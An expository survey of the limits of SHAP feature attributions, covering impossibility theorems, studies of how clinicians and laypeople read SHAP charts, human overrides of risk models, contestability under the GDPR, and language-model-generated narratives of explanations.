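In the documentation's waterfall example, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars greatly reduced one person's predicted chance of a high income. The waterfall chart cannot show how a different gain would have changed the prediction. The documentation also includes a scatter chart that plots the SHAP values for capital gains against the gains themselves. It shows that small gains lowered the predicted chance of a high income more than no gain did.

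A SHAP value measures how much a feature moves the output from a reference output, not how the output would respond if the feature changed. In the one-feature model *f*(*x*) = *x*², with a reference value of 0 and *x* = −2, the output is 4 and the reference output is 0, so *x* gets a SHAP value of +4. Raising *x* to −1 lowers the output from 4 to 1, so a positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. If the reference value is 2 instead, the SHAP value is zero, but the output is just as sensitive to small changes around *x* = −2.

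Enouen and Liu describe a SHAP value as a height, meaning how far a feature lifts the output above the reference. It does not give the slope, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes. A reader therefore cannot tell from a SHAP value alone whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

### A bar is not a recommendation

Apart from the problems with reading SHAP values as causes, they are a poor guide to what would change the model's own decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examines the letters in which lenders give the main reasons for a refusal, which are often the features with the highest attributions. It illustrates the problem with a model that uses only age and savings.

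| | Savings below 60,000 | Savings of 60,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Refuse | Approve |
| 60 or over | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose a model refuses a 65-year-old applicant with low savings, and the SHAP baseline is a younger applicant with enough savings. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Changing either the baseline's age or its savings to the applicant's value lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a SHAP value of −0.5. A letter that gave low savings as a reason for the refusal would be faithful to the SHAP values, but the model will refuse this applicant however much they save.

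Cheon and colleagues propose a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In another of their examples, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. It would always approve them with a guarantor. The scores are 2/3 for the number of loans, 1 for the guarantor and 0 for age, which nobody can choose to change.

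In one case from a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the four features with the largest SHAP values were all either impossible for the borrower to change or incapable of leading to approval. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could help.

A responsiveness score covers one feature at a time. If every score is zero, the applicant may have no way to get approved or may need to change two features at once. The score also doesn't include the size of the change needed, so a useful letter would have to add it.

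### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the examples so far is general for flexible models. Its theorems cover attributions that are both complete and linear. An attribution is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each part separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features.

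Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. When features are correlated, conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. It is therefore not linear in this sense, and the theorems as stated do not cover that case.

Two imaginary models, each with income as its only feature, show how the proof works. The applicant earns 40,000 euros and the baseline is a person who earns 60,000. Both models give the applicant a score of 50 and the baseline a score of 70, so SHAP attributes −20 to income in both. Between 35,000 and 45,000 euros, however, the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls. The second model's score then rises to 70 between 45,000 and 60,000 euros. Someone who sees only the −20 cannot tell which model produced it, or whether a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score.

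Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule for guessing the model's behaviour near a case from the attribution alone. Let *Spec* be the probability that the rule recognises a model whose score rises with income, and *Sens* the probability that it recognises one whose score falls. Each is the figure for the model of that kind on which the rule does worst. Then

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

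A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, which also adds up to 1.

The same limit applies to whether the output depends on a feature at all near the case being explained, so a SHAP value near zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues that concluded from such values that some criteria for admitting patients were irrelevant.

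The theorem needs two assumptions. First, some of the reference data must lie outside the range of changes in question, as the baseline income of 60,000 does. Second, the family of possible models must include ones that can behave either way near the case and are made of straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models do not, and their attributions reveal the direction of each effect.

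The limit describes the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP gives the wrong sign half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated an average over a simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, if the reference data meet a certain condition, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models.

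For example, if *n* = 2 and the reference data have an average *x* of 0 and an average *x*² of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. The attribution is negative and the slope is positive when *a* is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

To test whether attributions are more reliable for trained models than for arbitrary ones, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted how the output would respond. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME or the slope itself, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

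Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. A lender who wants to know whether an extra 5,000 euros of income would change a decision can alter the input and run the model again. Checking a whole range of values takes more runs, and they calculated how many. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 moves the output by at least 0.01. Five random trials give the right answer at least 92% of the time. With ten features changing together, a similar success rate takes about 20,000 trials.

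### Replies and later theorems

Enouen and Liu reply that these tests misuse SHAP, because they infer a curve's slope from its height at one point. This explains the failures, but readers who make the same inference can still be misled. Enouen and Liu also argue that a whole curve of SHAP values is more informative than a single value. They proved that such curves are enough to answer every question about a model if, and only if, the possible models contain no interactions between features.

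To check whether SHAP is reliable on a dataset, an analyst can train a generalised additive model without interactions and see whether it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. If it does, Enouen and Liu consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset.

Reproducing the predictions is the safer criterion, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. But even this can give false reassurance with the conditional SHAP values that Enouen and Liu use. The earlier model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ is additive and passes the check perfectly, yet conditional SHAP credits *x*₂. Their theory allows for this because it counts overlapping information between correlated features as an interaction.

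*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that different near-optimal models must rank some strongly correlated features in opposite orders. So when two features are strongly correlated, it means little that one has a longer bar than the other.

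*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if, for someone who already knows the prediction, it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced both. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth, which can treat two nearly identical applicants quite differently.

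Günther and colleagues conclude that a lender should either disclose how simple or stable its model is or provide explanations that hold for a whole region around the applicant. They call current explanations meaningless without such additions. That is too strong for someone who only wants to know how a prediction differs from the reference, because SHAP values still give a valid, if compressed, account of that difference. The theorems are a reason not to use SHAP values to predict what the model would do with other inputs.

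### What readers understand

Technical training does not prevent misreadings. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP charts and similar tools, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. All 15 saw three explanations of the same prediction, that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse: a SHAP chart, a list of changes in laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk, and a short rule. Several participants did not understand the SHAP chart's axis and units until the interviewer briefly explained them. Most then found the chart intuitive, and twelve of the 15 ranked it first.

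Haas and colleagues recorded what participants thought of the charts but did not test whether participants read them correctly. Some of the answers suggest that they did not. Nine participants spoke favourably of the SHAP chart as a guide to the prediction's accuracy or reliability, but SHAP values add up in the same way whether a prediction is right or wrong. One cardiologist would have used the chart when deciding medication doses.

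Participants were more critical of the explanation that listed changes. They pointed out that one suggested sodium level would be fatal and that a doctor might wrongly give a transfusion just to raise haemoglobin. The clinicians could see that some changes were absurd because this format stated each one. A SHAP bar leaves the reader to imagine the change, so a mistaken idea is harder to notice.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested comprehension with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The participants read about fictitious patients whose risk of stomach or gullet cancer came from QCancer, a prediction tool for British family doctors. They saw SHAP charts, as well as charts or text from a simpler method called occlusion, which resets one feature to a healthy baseline and measures how much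 the prediction changes.

One patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the occlusion text, difficulty swallowing had increased this risk by 30.8 percentage points compared with no difficulty, which means the model would predict a risk of about 1% without this symptom. However, the numbers no longer add up to the prediction. The contributions of the patient's six features sum to 108 points, because several features reinforce one another and occlusion counts their shared effect once for each feature.

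Most participants could find the most important feature: 72% of the public and 86% of the students did so in at least three of four attempts. They did much worse at picking the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For SHAP, the estimated success rates were about 32% for the public and 24% for the students, neither reliably better than guessing. For occlusion, they were 24% for the public and 39% for the students, and only the students' result was clearly above chance.

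The SHAP charts came with a written description close to the correct option, so a caption alone was evidently not enough. But the options were abstract, and Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard. Someone could fail it and still use the chart sensibly.

Both groups felt they understood the occlusion text better than the SHAP chart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public's average rating was 6.6 for the text and 5.6 for the SHAP chart, and the students' ratings were 6.7 and 6.2. The occlusion chart had no clear advantage over the SHAP chart, which suggests using text mattered more than the method, but the study had no text version of SHAP to confirm this. It also did not compare text with charts on the comprehension task, so it shows that people find text clearer but not that they understand it better.

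### Training and format

A hospital in Taiwan gave 156 nurses an hour of training in a new scheduling system, including how to interpret SHAP (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*). Afterwards, 82 of the nurses regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, and 122 said the explanations helped them understand their shifts. Shia and colleagues measured how often nurses viewed the explanations but not whether they read them correctly, and they name this as a gap.

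That test would be especially useful here because the SHAP values explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on, while a separate program drew up the schedule, subject to staffing rules and other nurses' preferences. A nurse who took the chart as the full reason for a night shift would have misunderstood it. One manager reported showing the explanations to nurses who questioned their shifts, and complaints fell. That benefits the hospital, but an explanation that nurses misunderstood could also reduce complaints.

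Changing the format is an easier option. Antoniadi and colleagues first showed their ALS model's predictions with a force plot. Eight of the 28 health professionals invited to a survey replied, and their answers showed some uncertainty about the explanations, even though the model had only three features. The team switched to a bar chart with a verbal description of each feature's effect, as one respondent had suggested. The survey covered only the force plot, so it cannot show whether the change worked.

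Hardly anyone needs training to find the longest bar in a SHAP chart. Judging by the interviews with heart specialists, a few minutes of explanation seem to settle questions about the axis and colours. It is harder to understand that a bar doesn't show how much the prediction would change if the feature changed, or whether someone should change it, and none of these studies tested whether training teaches this. For readers who want to know what would change a prediction, it is better to show the model's prediction for a changed input, such as "With no missed payments, your predicted risk would be 15%."

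An organisation can easily test whether its readers understand a SHAP chart by showing them one, asking whether the prediction would rise or fall if a particular feature increased slightly, and running the model to find the answer. Readers who answer confidently from the chart alone do not yet understand it, even if their answer is right.

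## Finding facts about the case that the model never received

Outside context is information about a case that the model's features don't include, such as a loan applicant's new job contract or something a patient told the doctor but nobody entered in the records.

### Why a missing fact has no bar

Suppose a patient's expected stay in hospital, in days, is

outcome = 2*X* + 3*U*

where *X* is a test result in the records and *U* is the severity of a condition that nobody records. In the training data, *U* averages 0.8*X*. A model that has only *X* can do no better than assume the average, so it learns 2*X* + 3(0.8*X*) = 4.4*X*.

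For a patient with *X* = 1 and a reference value of 0, the model predicts 4.4 days and SHAP attributes all 4.4 to *X*. Of these, 2 days are the effect of *X* itself and 2.4 are the average effect of *U*, for which *X* is a proxy. If the patient's doctor knows that *U* = 0, the expected stay is 2 days, but the chart doesn't show this.

The efficiency axiom requires the attributions to add up to 4.4, and *X* already accounts for all of it, so nothing in the explanation shows that *U* is missing. An analyst could add a row for *U*, but the model's output never changes with *U*, so interventional SHAP would give it zero by the dummy axiom. A reader could easily conclude from that zero that the condition is irrelevant to this patient, when it is the reason the prediction is wrong.

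Another patient with *X* = 1 might have *U* = 2 and an expected stay of 8 days. SHAP uses only the model, the patient's features and the reference data, so both patients get the same chart. Training in reading charts would not help anyone tell the two patients apart.

The same is true of models that process text. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, explained how FinBERT, a language model for financial text, scored a sentence reporting strong quarterly earnings. The sentence scored 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, while a neutral baseline sentence scored −0.04. The explanation attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to the word "strong". Chen and Guo used financial knowledge to check that such attributions make sense, but did not change the model. An analyst who knew that the company had faked its accounts would ignore the sentence, but FinBERT would still score it 0.94.

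*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives two examples of unrecorded facts: preferences that patients tell their doctors, and what a caller says to a child welfare hotline. It also suggests a way to narrow the search. If an analyst can predict the experts' decisions almost perfectly from the recorded features, those decisions cannot depend much on anything else. If the decisions are hard to predict, the experts may be using unrecorded facts, or they may be inconsistent.

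### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to be worth including in the formula, but this one is easy to confirm, and there is little doubt that it will keep him from going.

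Meehl did not think such cases justified relying on judgement in general. His 1954 book reviewed about twenty comparisons of statistical methods with informal clinical judgement, and the statistical method did at least as well in every one.

Making exceptions to a model's decisions is risky if the model is usually right. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 80% of them right. Someone who reverses its decisions at random will be right in only 20% of those cases. To improve on the model, they have to be right in more than half of the cases they reverse. Reversals based on a fact like a broken leg easily meet that standard, but those based on a vague impression of the person may not.

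Even a relevant fact can lead to the wrong correction, because the model may already have allowed for part of it. If the doctor learns that *U* = 1, it is tempting to add the full effect of 3 days and expect 7.4. But the model's 4.4 already includes 2.4 days for *U*, and the right answer is 5. The correction is

$$3\,(U - 0.8X)$$

which is 0.6 here. If *U* turns out to be 0.8, the doctor has learned something true and important about the patient and should not change the prediction at all. SHAP does not help with this, because it reports the 2.4 as part of the contribution of *X*.

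### When overrides help and when they harm

The largest body of evidence here comes from the supervision of offenders in the United States. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision. Probation officers score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total places the person in one of four risk levels. Officers can override the level. Some overrides follow a policy for a whole category of people, mainly those convicted of sex offences. The rest are discretionary, and the officer must justify them in full in writing. A supervisor must approve every override.

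Officers overrode the level for 10.6% of people, nearly always upwards. The table shows how well the original and the adjusted levels predicted who would be arrested again within two years. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
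| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex offence policy worsened prediction the most because it put 93% of the people it covered in the highest level, which erased nearly all the differences between them. The policy is a rule about a category, so it has little in common with Meehl's broken-leg case. Discretionary overrides are closer to that case, and they also worsened prediction, though by much less. Officers most often cited substance abuse (25%), and almost 10% cited criminal history. The score already included both, so many officers were probably counting the same fact twice.

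A higher risk level brings closer supervision, which may have prevented some arrests and made the overrides look worse than they were. Cohen and colleagues reply that 15% of the overridden group were arrested again under either classification, but the two rates had to match because both classifications contain the same people. The study therefore can't fully separate poor judgement from effective supervision.

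Most of the other studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that prediction got worse with overrides. In a Canadian sample, it got worse in the overridden cases even though most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the decline was not statistically significant.

Results for a whole profession can hide large differences between its members. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Such decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed new statistical tools. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the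 algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would therefore prevent the mistakes of most judges but also lose the better decisions of that 10%.

People may do better when their job includes gathering new facts. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm's warnings to help students at risk of dropping out. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students in the programme. The advisers' notes show that they drew on information the algorithm did not have, such as students' personal circumstances, money problems and career plans. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher than in the control group, although none of the other ten institutions in the wider trial had significant positive results.

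To test whether advisers had used outside context well, Schechtman and colleagues compared students who would have looked the same to an algorithm. If an adviser's choice of action is still related to how these students did later, the adviser may have known something that the algorithm did not. Five kinds of action passed this test, and they made up about two thirds of all actions taken. However, an action that advisers chose at random would also pass if it worked. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot establish whether advisers used outside context well, and they call the actions only "plausibly" expert.

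For an organisation that has both people and algorithms, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) proposes asking whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm the organisation could realistically use, rather than whether people or algorithms are better on average. The paper argues that where people have information missing from the training data, there is reason to believe that no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make them unnecessary.

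### What justifies reversing a decision

The person affected often knows the missing fact when the decision-maker does not. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. They judge the decision by the decision-maker's own standards. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it accepts some risk and approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. Something can therefore be wrong at any of four levels.

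| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features justify approval | Wrong feature values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for this applicant or a similar one | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
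| Somewhere inaccuracy | The predicted probability is wrong for this applicant or a similar one | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have received the opposite decision. An Anchor is a set of conditions, such as a long loan and an almost empty account, under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. People often hope to spot something absurd in such explanations. In one example, a model trained on the German Credit data refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money made approval more likely.

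This shows that the model makes a mistake somewhere near this applicant, which isn't enough to justify reversing the refusal. Perhaps both loans deserved refusal and the mistake was to approve the larger one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind means there is an error nearby, and they give examples in which the decision itself is right.

In their counterexamples, a person's true probability of repaying equals a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as *x* goes to 1. A person with *x* = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8. LIME correctly shows that a higher *x* would lower this estimate, even though it would make the person more likely to repay. The model's estimate is wrong, but the model still correctly approves this person, whose true probability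 of repaying is 0.6.

These proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, but not SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues say in passing that a version called counterfactual Shapley values would do even worse, because it relies on the model's output for cases far from the applicant. They also believe that analysing more methods would not change their conclusion.

Their own example supports this for ordinary SHAP. With a reference value of *x* = 0, the person at 0.6 gets a SHAP value of +0.8, which looks sensible and hides the error that LIME reveals. With a reference value of 0.5, where the estimate is 1, the SHAP value is −0.2, which looks absurd although the decision is right. The two hospital patients are enough to prove the point for facts outside the features, because their SHAP charts are identical but only one of them has a shorter stay than the model predicts.

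### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues then discuss evidence that can be more informative, starting with what they call predictive multiplicity, which is disagreement among models that the bank had equal reason to choose. Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times with different random settings, and 70 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70% are, so a model picked at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

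That is a strong reason to review the case but a weak one for reversing the decision, since most of the models still refuse. The bound describes a random model from the process, and the bank can't use it to determine which side is right. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. A 70–30 split among the models seems to meet only the standard for a review.

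A wrong feature value is a more straightforward reason to overturn a decision. If the bank's file contains somebody else's court judgment and the model would approve the applicant without it, the refusal should not stand. The bank could defend the refusal only if it doubted its own model. Huang and Grote describe an applicant who is refused a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income. A counterfactual that happened to concern debt might reveal a mistake in the record, but showing her the record and asking whether it is correct would be much simpler.

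The broken leg is an example of the remaining kind, overruling evidence. The model and the recorded features may both be right, but another fact about the person would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and a version history of the essay, which a professor would take into account but a model with a fixed list of features cannot. Similarly, in the hospital example, if the hospital reserves a bed for everyone whose predicted stay is over 3 days, the fact that *U* = 0 overrules the reservation.

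They support this with the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and with a theorem. The theorem states that if two models make the best possible use of their features, the one with more features will, on average, make no more wrong decisions than the other. The proof works only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose a cautious bank approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. A group with an 82% chance gets approved, and 18% of the decisions are wrong. If a new fact splits the group into halves with chances of 79% and 85%, the bank will refuse the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and 47% of the decisions will be wrong. The principle still holds, because a bank that sets such a threshold considers a default much worse than a lost customer, and the new fact helps when the errors are weighted that way.

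In practice, the new fact's effect is often hard to estimate because usually nobody has a model that includes it. The doctor in the hospital example knew that *U* = 0 and that each unit of *U* adds 3 days. An applicant who has just signed a contract for a better job knows the fact but not how much it changes the probability of repaying. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate. They think decision-makers should be most open to new evidence when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the case is uncertain.

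An example from Huang and Grote shows how easily such an argument can fail. A hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets contain less iron. The patient has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to cause an excess of iron, so this pattern does not apply. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may still be right. The diagnosis is therefore enough to justify reviewing the prediction, but not reversing it.

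Attributions can still help at the start of this process. A patient who sees that diet raised the predicted risk knows which assumption to examine. Huang and Grote make a similar case for counterfactuals, and suggest letting people ask the model several questions of their own. They also recommend case workers who know which facts tend to matter, since people often don't realise that a fact about them is relevant. Both proposals cost money, and unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data.

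### The legal right to contest

European law already gives people some means of bringing in outside facts. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision has the right to human intervention and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". In SCHUFA (2023), a credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly. In CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), it held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually used to assess them.

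That sort of explanation covers the data in the company's file. To add a fact that is missing from the file, a person has to use the right to express a point of view. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right should let people submit evidence about features the model never had. They also argue that the GDPR may entitle people to see their own data, try other inputs and learn whether equally good models disagree. This is an interpretation, since the regulation gives little detail on what contesting a decision involves. They concede that companies may object to the cost and to exposing trade secrets, but reply that the right to contest could become meaningless without such evidence.

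### Remedies that change the prediction

Once someone finds a relevant fact, it has to affect the decision. The table compares the options for the patient with *X* = 1 and *U* = 0, using a reference value of 0 for both variables.

| Remedy | Model's prediction | Figure used in the decision | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.4 | *X* +4.4 |
| Record *U* and retrain the model | 2 | 2 | *X* +2, *U* 0 |
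| Fix the effect of *X* at 2 | 2 | 2 | *X* +2 |
| Override the prediction | 4.4 | 2 | *X* +4.4 |
| Mention *U* only in the explanation | 4.4 | 4.4 | *X* +4.4 |

Recording the fact as a feature is the most complete remedy. With *U* in the data, the model can learn 2*X* + 3*U*, and SHAP can show what *U* contributes. Compared with a typical patient who has *X* = 1 and *U* = 0.8, this patient gets 0 for *X* and −2.4 for *U*. The −2.4 reflects the fact the doctor knew, which was missing from the first chart.

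But the hospital needs enough past cases with *U* recorded. If a condition affects one patient in 10,000, a dataset of 5,000 patients will more likely than not contain no examples. The hospital also has to record the right fact. For the pneumonia patients with asthma, the missing fact was the treatment they went on to receive.

**Features from text.** The missing fact is often in a written note that the model cannot use. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) uses language models to turn text into named features. One language model proposes about 90 features at a time, such as how closely a reviewer seems to have read a book, and lists a few possible values for each. A cheaper one reads every text and picks a value for each feature. The method then tests which features improve a tree ensemble's predictions. The first language model receives pairs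 of cases that the ensemble ranked in the wrong order and proposes new features to separate them. The final model uses at most ten features.

Adding these features improved the AUC on all three datasets. Adding two standard numerical summaries of the text as well improved it further.

| Prediction | Without text | With ten named features | With numerical summaries as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a crowdfunding project succeeds | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
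| Whether readers find a book review helpful | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Whether a programming question is of high quality | 0.854 | 0.932 | 0.970 |

The new features are inputs to the model, so they receive SHAP values. For one review that the model confidently rated helpful, the reviewer's engagement with ideas contributed +0.36, a close reading of the book +0.18 and the five-star rating +0.09. With a numerical summary, the SHAP chart would instead have had a bar labelled something like "dimension 14". The last column of the table shows how much performance dropped without such summaries, which was a little for crowdfunding and more for programming questions.

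SHAP credits the value that the language model picked, so if the language model misread the text, the mistake will appear in the chart as a fact about the case. Barlier and Skrlj warn that language models can also add their own biases, and that sending them personal texts raises privacy problems. In an advertising system, the extra features made predictions 30 to 50% slower.

The method is also poor at finding rare facts that matter greatly in a single case, such as a broken leg. It keeps a feature only if the feature improves predictions across the dataset, and a fact that matters enormously to one person in 10,000 will hardly do that. It also can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. It is best suited to common, useful facts that are buried in text.

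Experts can also change the model directly, for example by redrawing a curve in an additive model. If medical research has established that each unit of *X* adds 2 days, an analyst can fix its effect at 2. The prediction is then right for the patient with *U* = 0, but 2.4 days too low for the average patient with *X* = 1, who stays 4.4 days. General knowledge can correct a pattern that is wrong for everyone, but it cannot identify which patient has an unusual value of *U*.

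A human override may be the only remedy when the missing fact is rare or newly discovered. The federal supervision data show that a written justification and a supervisor's approval are not enough to make overrides accurate. The override form should also ask how the person confirmed the fact, whether it is already among the model's features, and whether another feature could be a proxy for it. These questions are meant to reduce double counting, though none of these studies tested whether they do.

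The record should keep the original prediction, the revised one and the outcome. An organisation can then check whether each person's overrides improve on the model. This check matters if only one judge in ten does better than the model. The comparison will be incomplete wherever a decision prevents the outcome. For example, a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

Clinicians' overrides can also show what information the model lacks. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) separates overrides based on private information from those based on a different judgement of the same information. If a doctor rejects a recommendation because the patient has admitted to not taking the medicine, and the chart does not mention this, the remedy is to record such information. If the doctor had the same test results as the system but disagreed about what to do, a new feature would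 not help. The paper notes that clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so somebody has to ask for the reason or infer it.

**Context in the explanation only.** Adding the fact to the text that accompanies the chart, whether a doctor types it in or a language model retrieves it from a document, leaves the prediction at 4.4 days. The note is useful if it prompts someone to override the prediction. Otherwise it can do harm, because a patient who reads "the model predicts a stay of 4.4 days; you do not have the condition" will assume that the prediction accounts for this fact. The note should state that it does not and, if known, how much the fact would change the prediction.

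## Adding outside knowledge with a language model

A language model can turn a SHAP chart into a few paragraphs of prose without changing the prediction. The prose can include information that the chart lacks, such as what a laboratory test measures or why lenders worry about missed payments.

Two systems set the pattern, as He and Martens (2026) recount in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. XAIstories, by Martens and colleagues, turned SHAP values into short stories about a prediction. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues, added a second language model that graded what the first one wrote. Most later systems follow some version of these steps:

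1. Compute the SHAP values for the case and rank the features by absolute size.
2. Put the top few in a table with each feature's SHAP value, the person's own value, the average value and a description in plain words.
3. Search a collection of documents or the web for related passages and add them to the table. This step is optional, and engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation.
4. Ask a language model to write the narrative, with instructions on length, order and audience.
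5. Compare the narrative with the table and send it back for correction if they disagree.

He and Martens limited their narratives to four features and ten sentences. For the applicant in the waterfall chart, a language model might write: "The model puts your risk of default at 40%. Two missed payments contributed most. Your debts, at 45% of your income, and your nine-year-old account raised the risk further." This narrative reads well but misstates the effect of the account's age, which lowered the risk.

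### Descriptions from the user and knowledge from the language model

Outside knowledge is safest when it comes from the people who built the model, because they know what each column means. *ContextualSHAP* lets them supply readable feature names, descriptions and background. They can also choose the language and the reader's level of expertise. The tool defines the symbols on the chart because ChatGPT had sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the person.

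Seven people rated, from 1 to 5, how well they understood three versions of an explanation from a model of liver disease.

| Readers | Chart alone | Chart with generic text | Chart with *ContextualSHAP* text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laypeople | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

For the laypeople, having any text made more difference than the added context. The doctors saw little difference between the two texts and preferred short ones. These ratings are only a first indication because so few people took part, and they measure how well people felt they understood.

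The language model also adds information that wasn't in its input. In the liver example, one patient had a very high level of the enzyme GGT, which the generated text described as "possibly due to alcohol use". The dataset contained laboratory results and demographic details but nothing about drinking. Alcohol can raise GGT, but a patient could easily mistake this general fact for a finding about themselves.

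In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let such additions build up over ten revisions. They trained a model of rice yields on 66 yearly records from 26 Japanese fields and gave its beeswarm chart to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote advice for farmers. In each later round, Claude wrote code for further charts and statistics, received the results and rewrote the advice. It could not search the web. Twelve crop scientists and 14 language models then rated all eleven versions, presented in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7.

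| Raters | First version | Best version | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The best versions scored 33% and 30% higher than the first. After that the advice became longer and more abstract, and the scores fell. After ten rounds of revision, the scientists rated the final version well below the first, but the language models rated it above the first, so a team that relied on language models as judges would have thought the revisions had helped.

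Scores for attention to costs kept rising until late in the process, but the data contained no economic variables, so Claude was making economic arguments without any figures from the farm. All eleven versions come from a single run on one farm, so the best stopping point could differ in other runs or on other farms.

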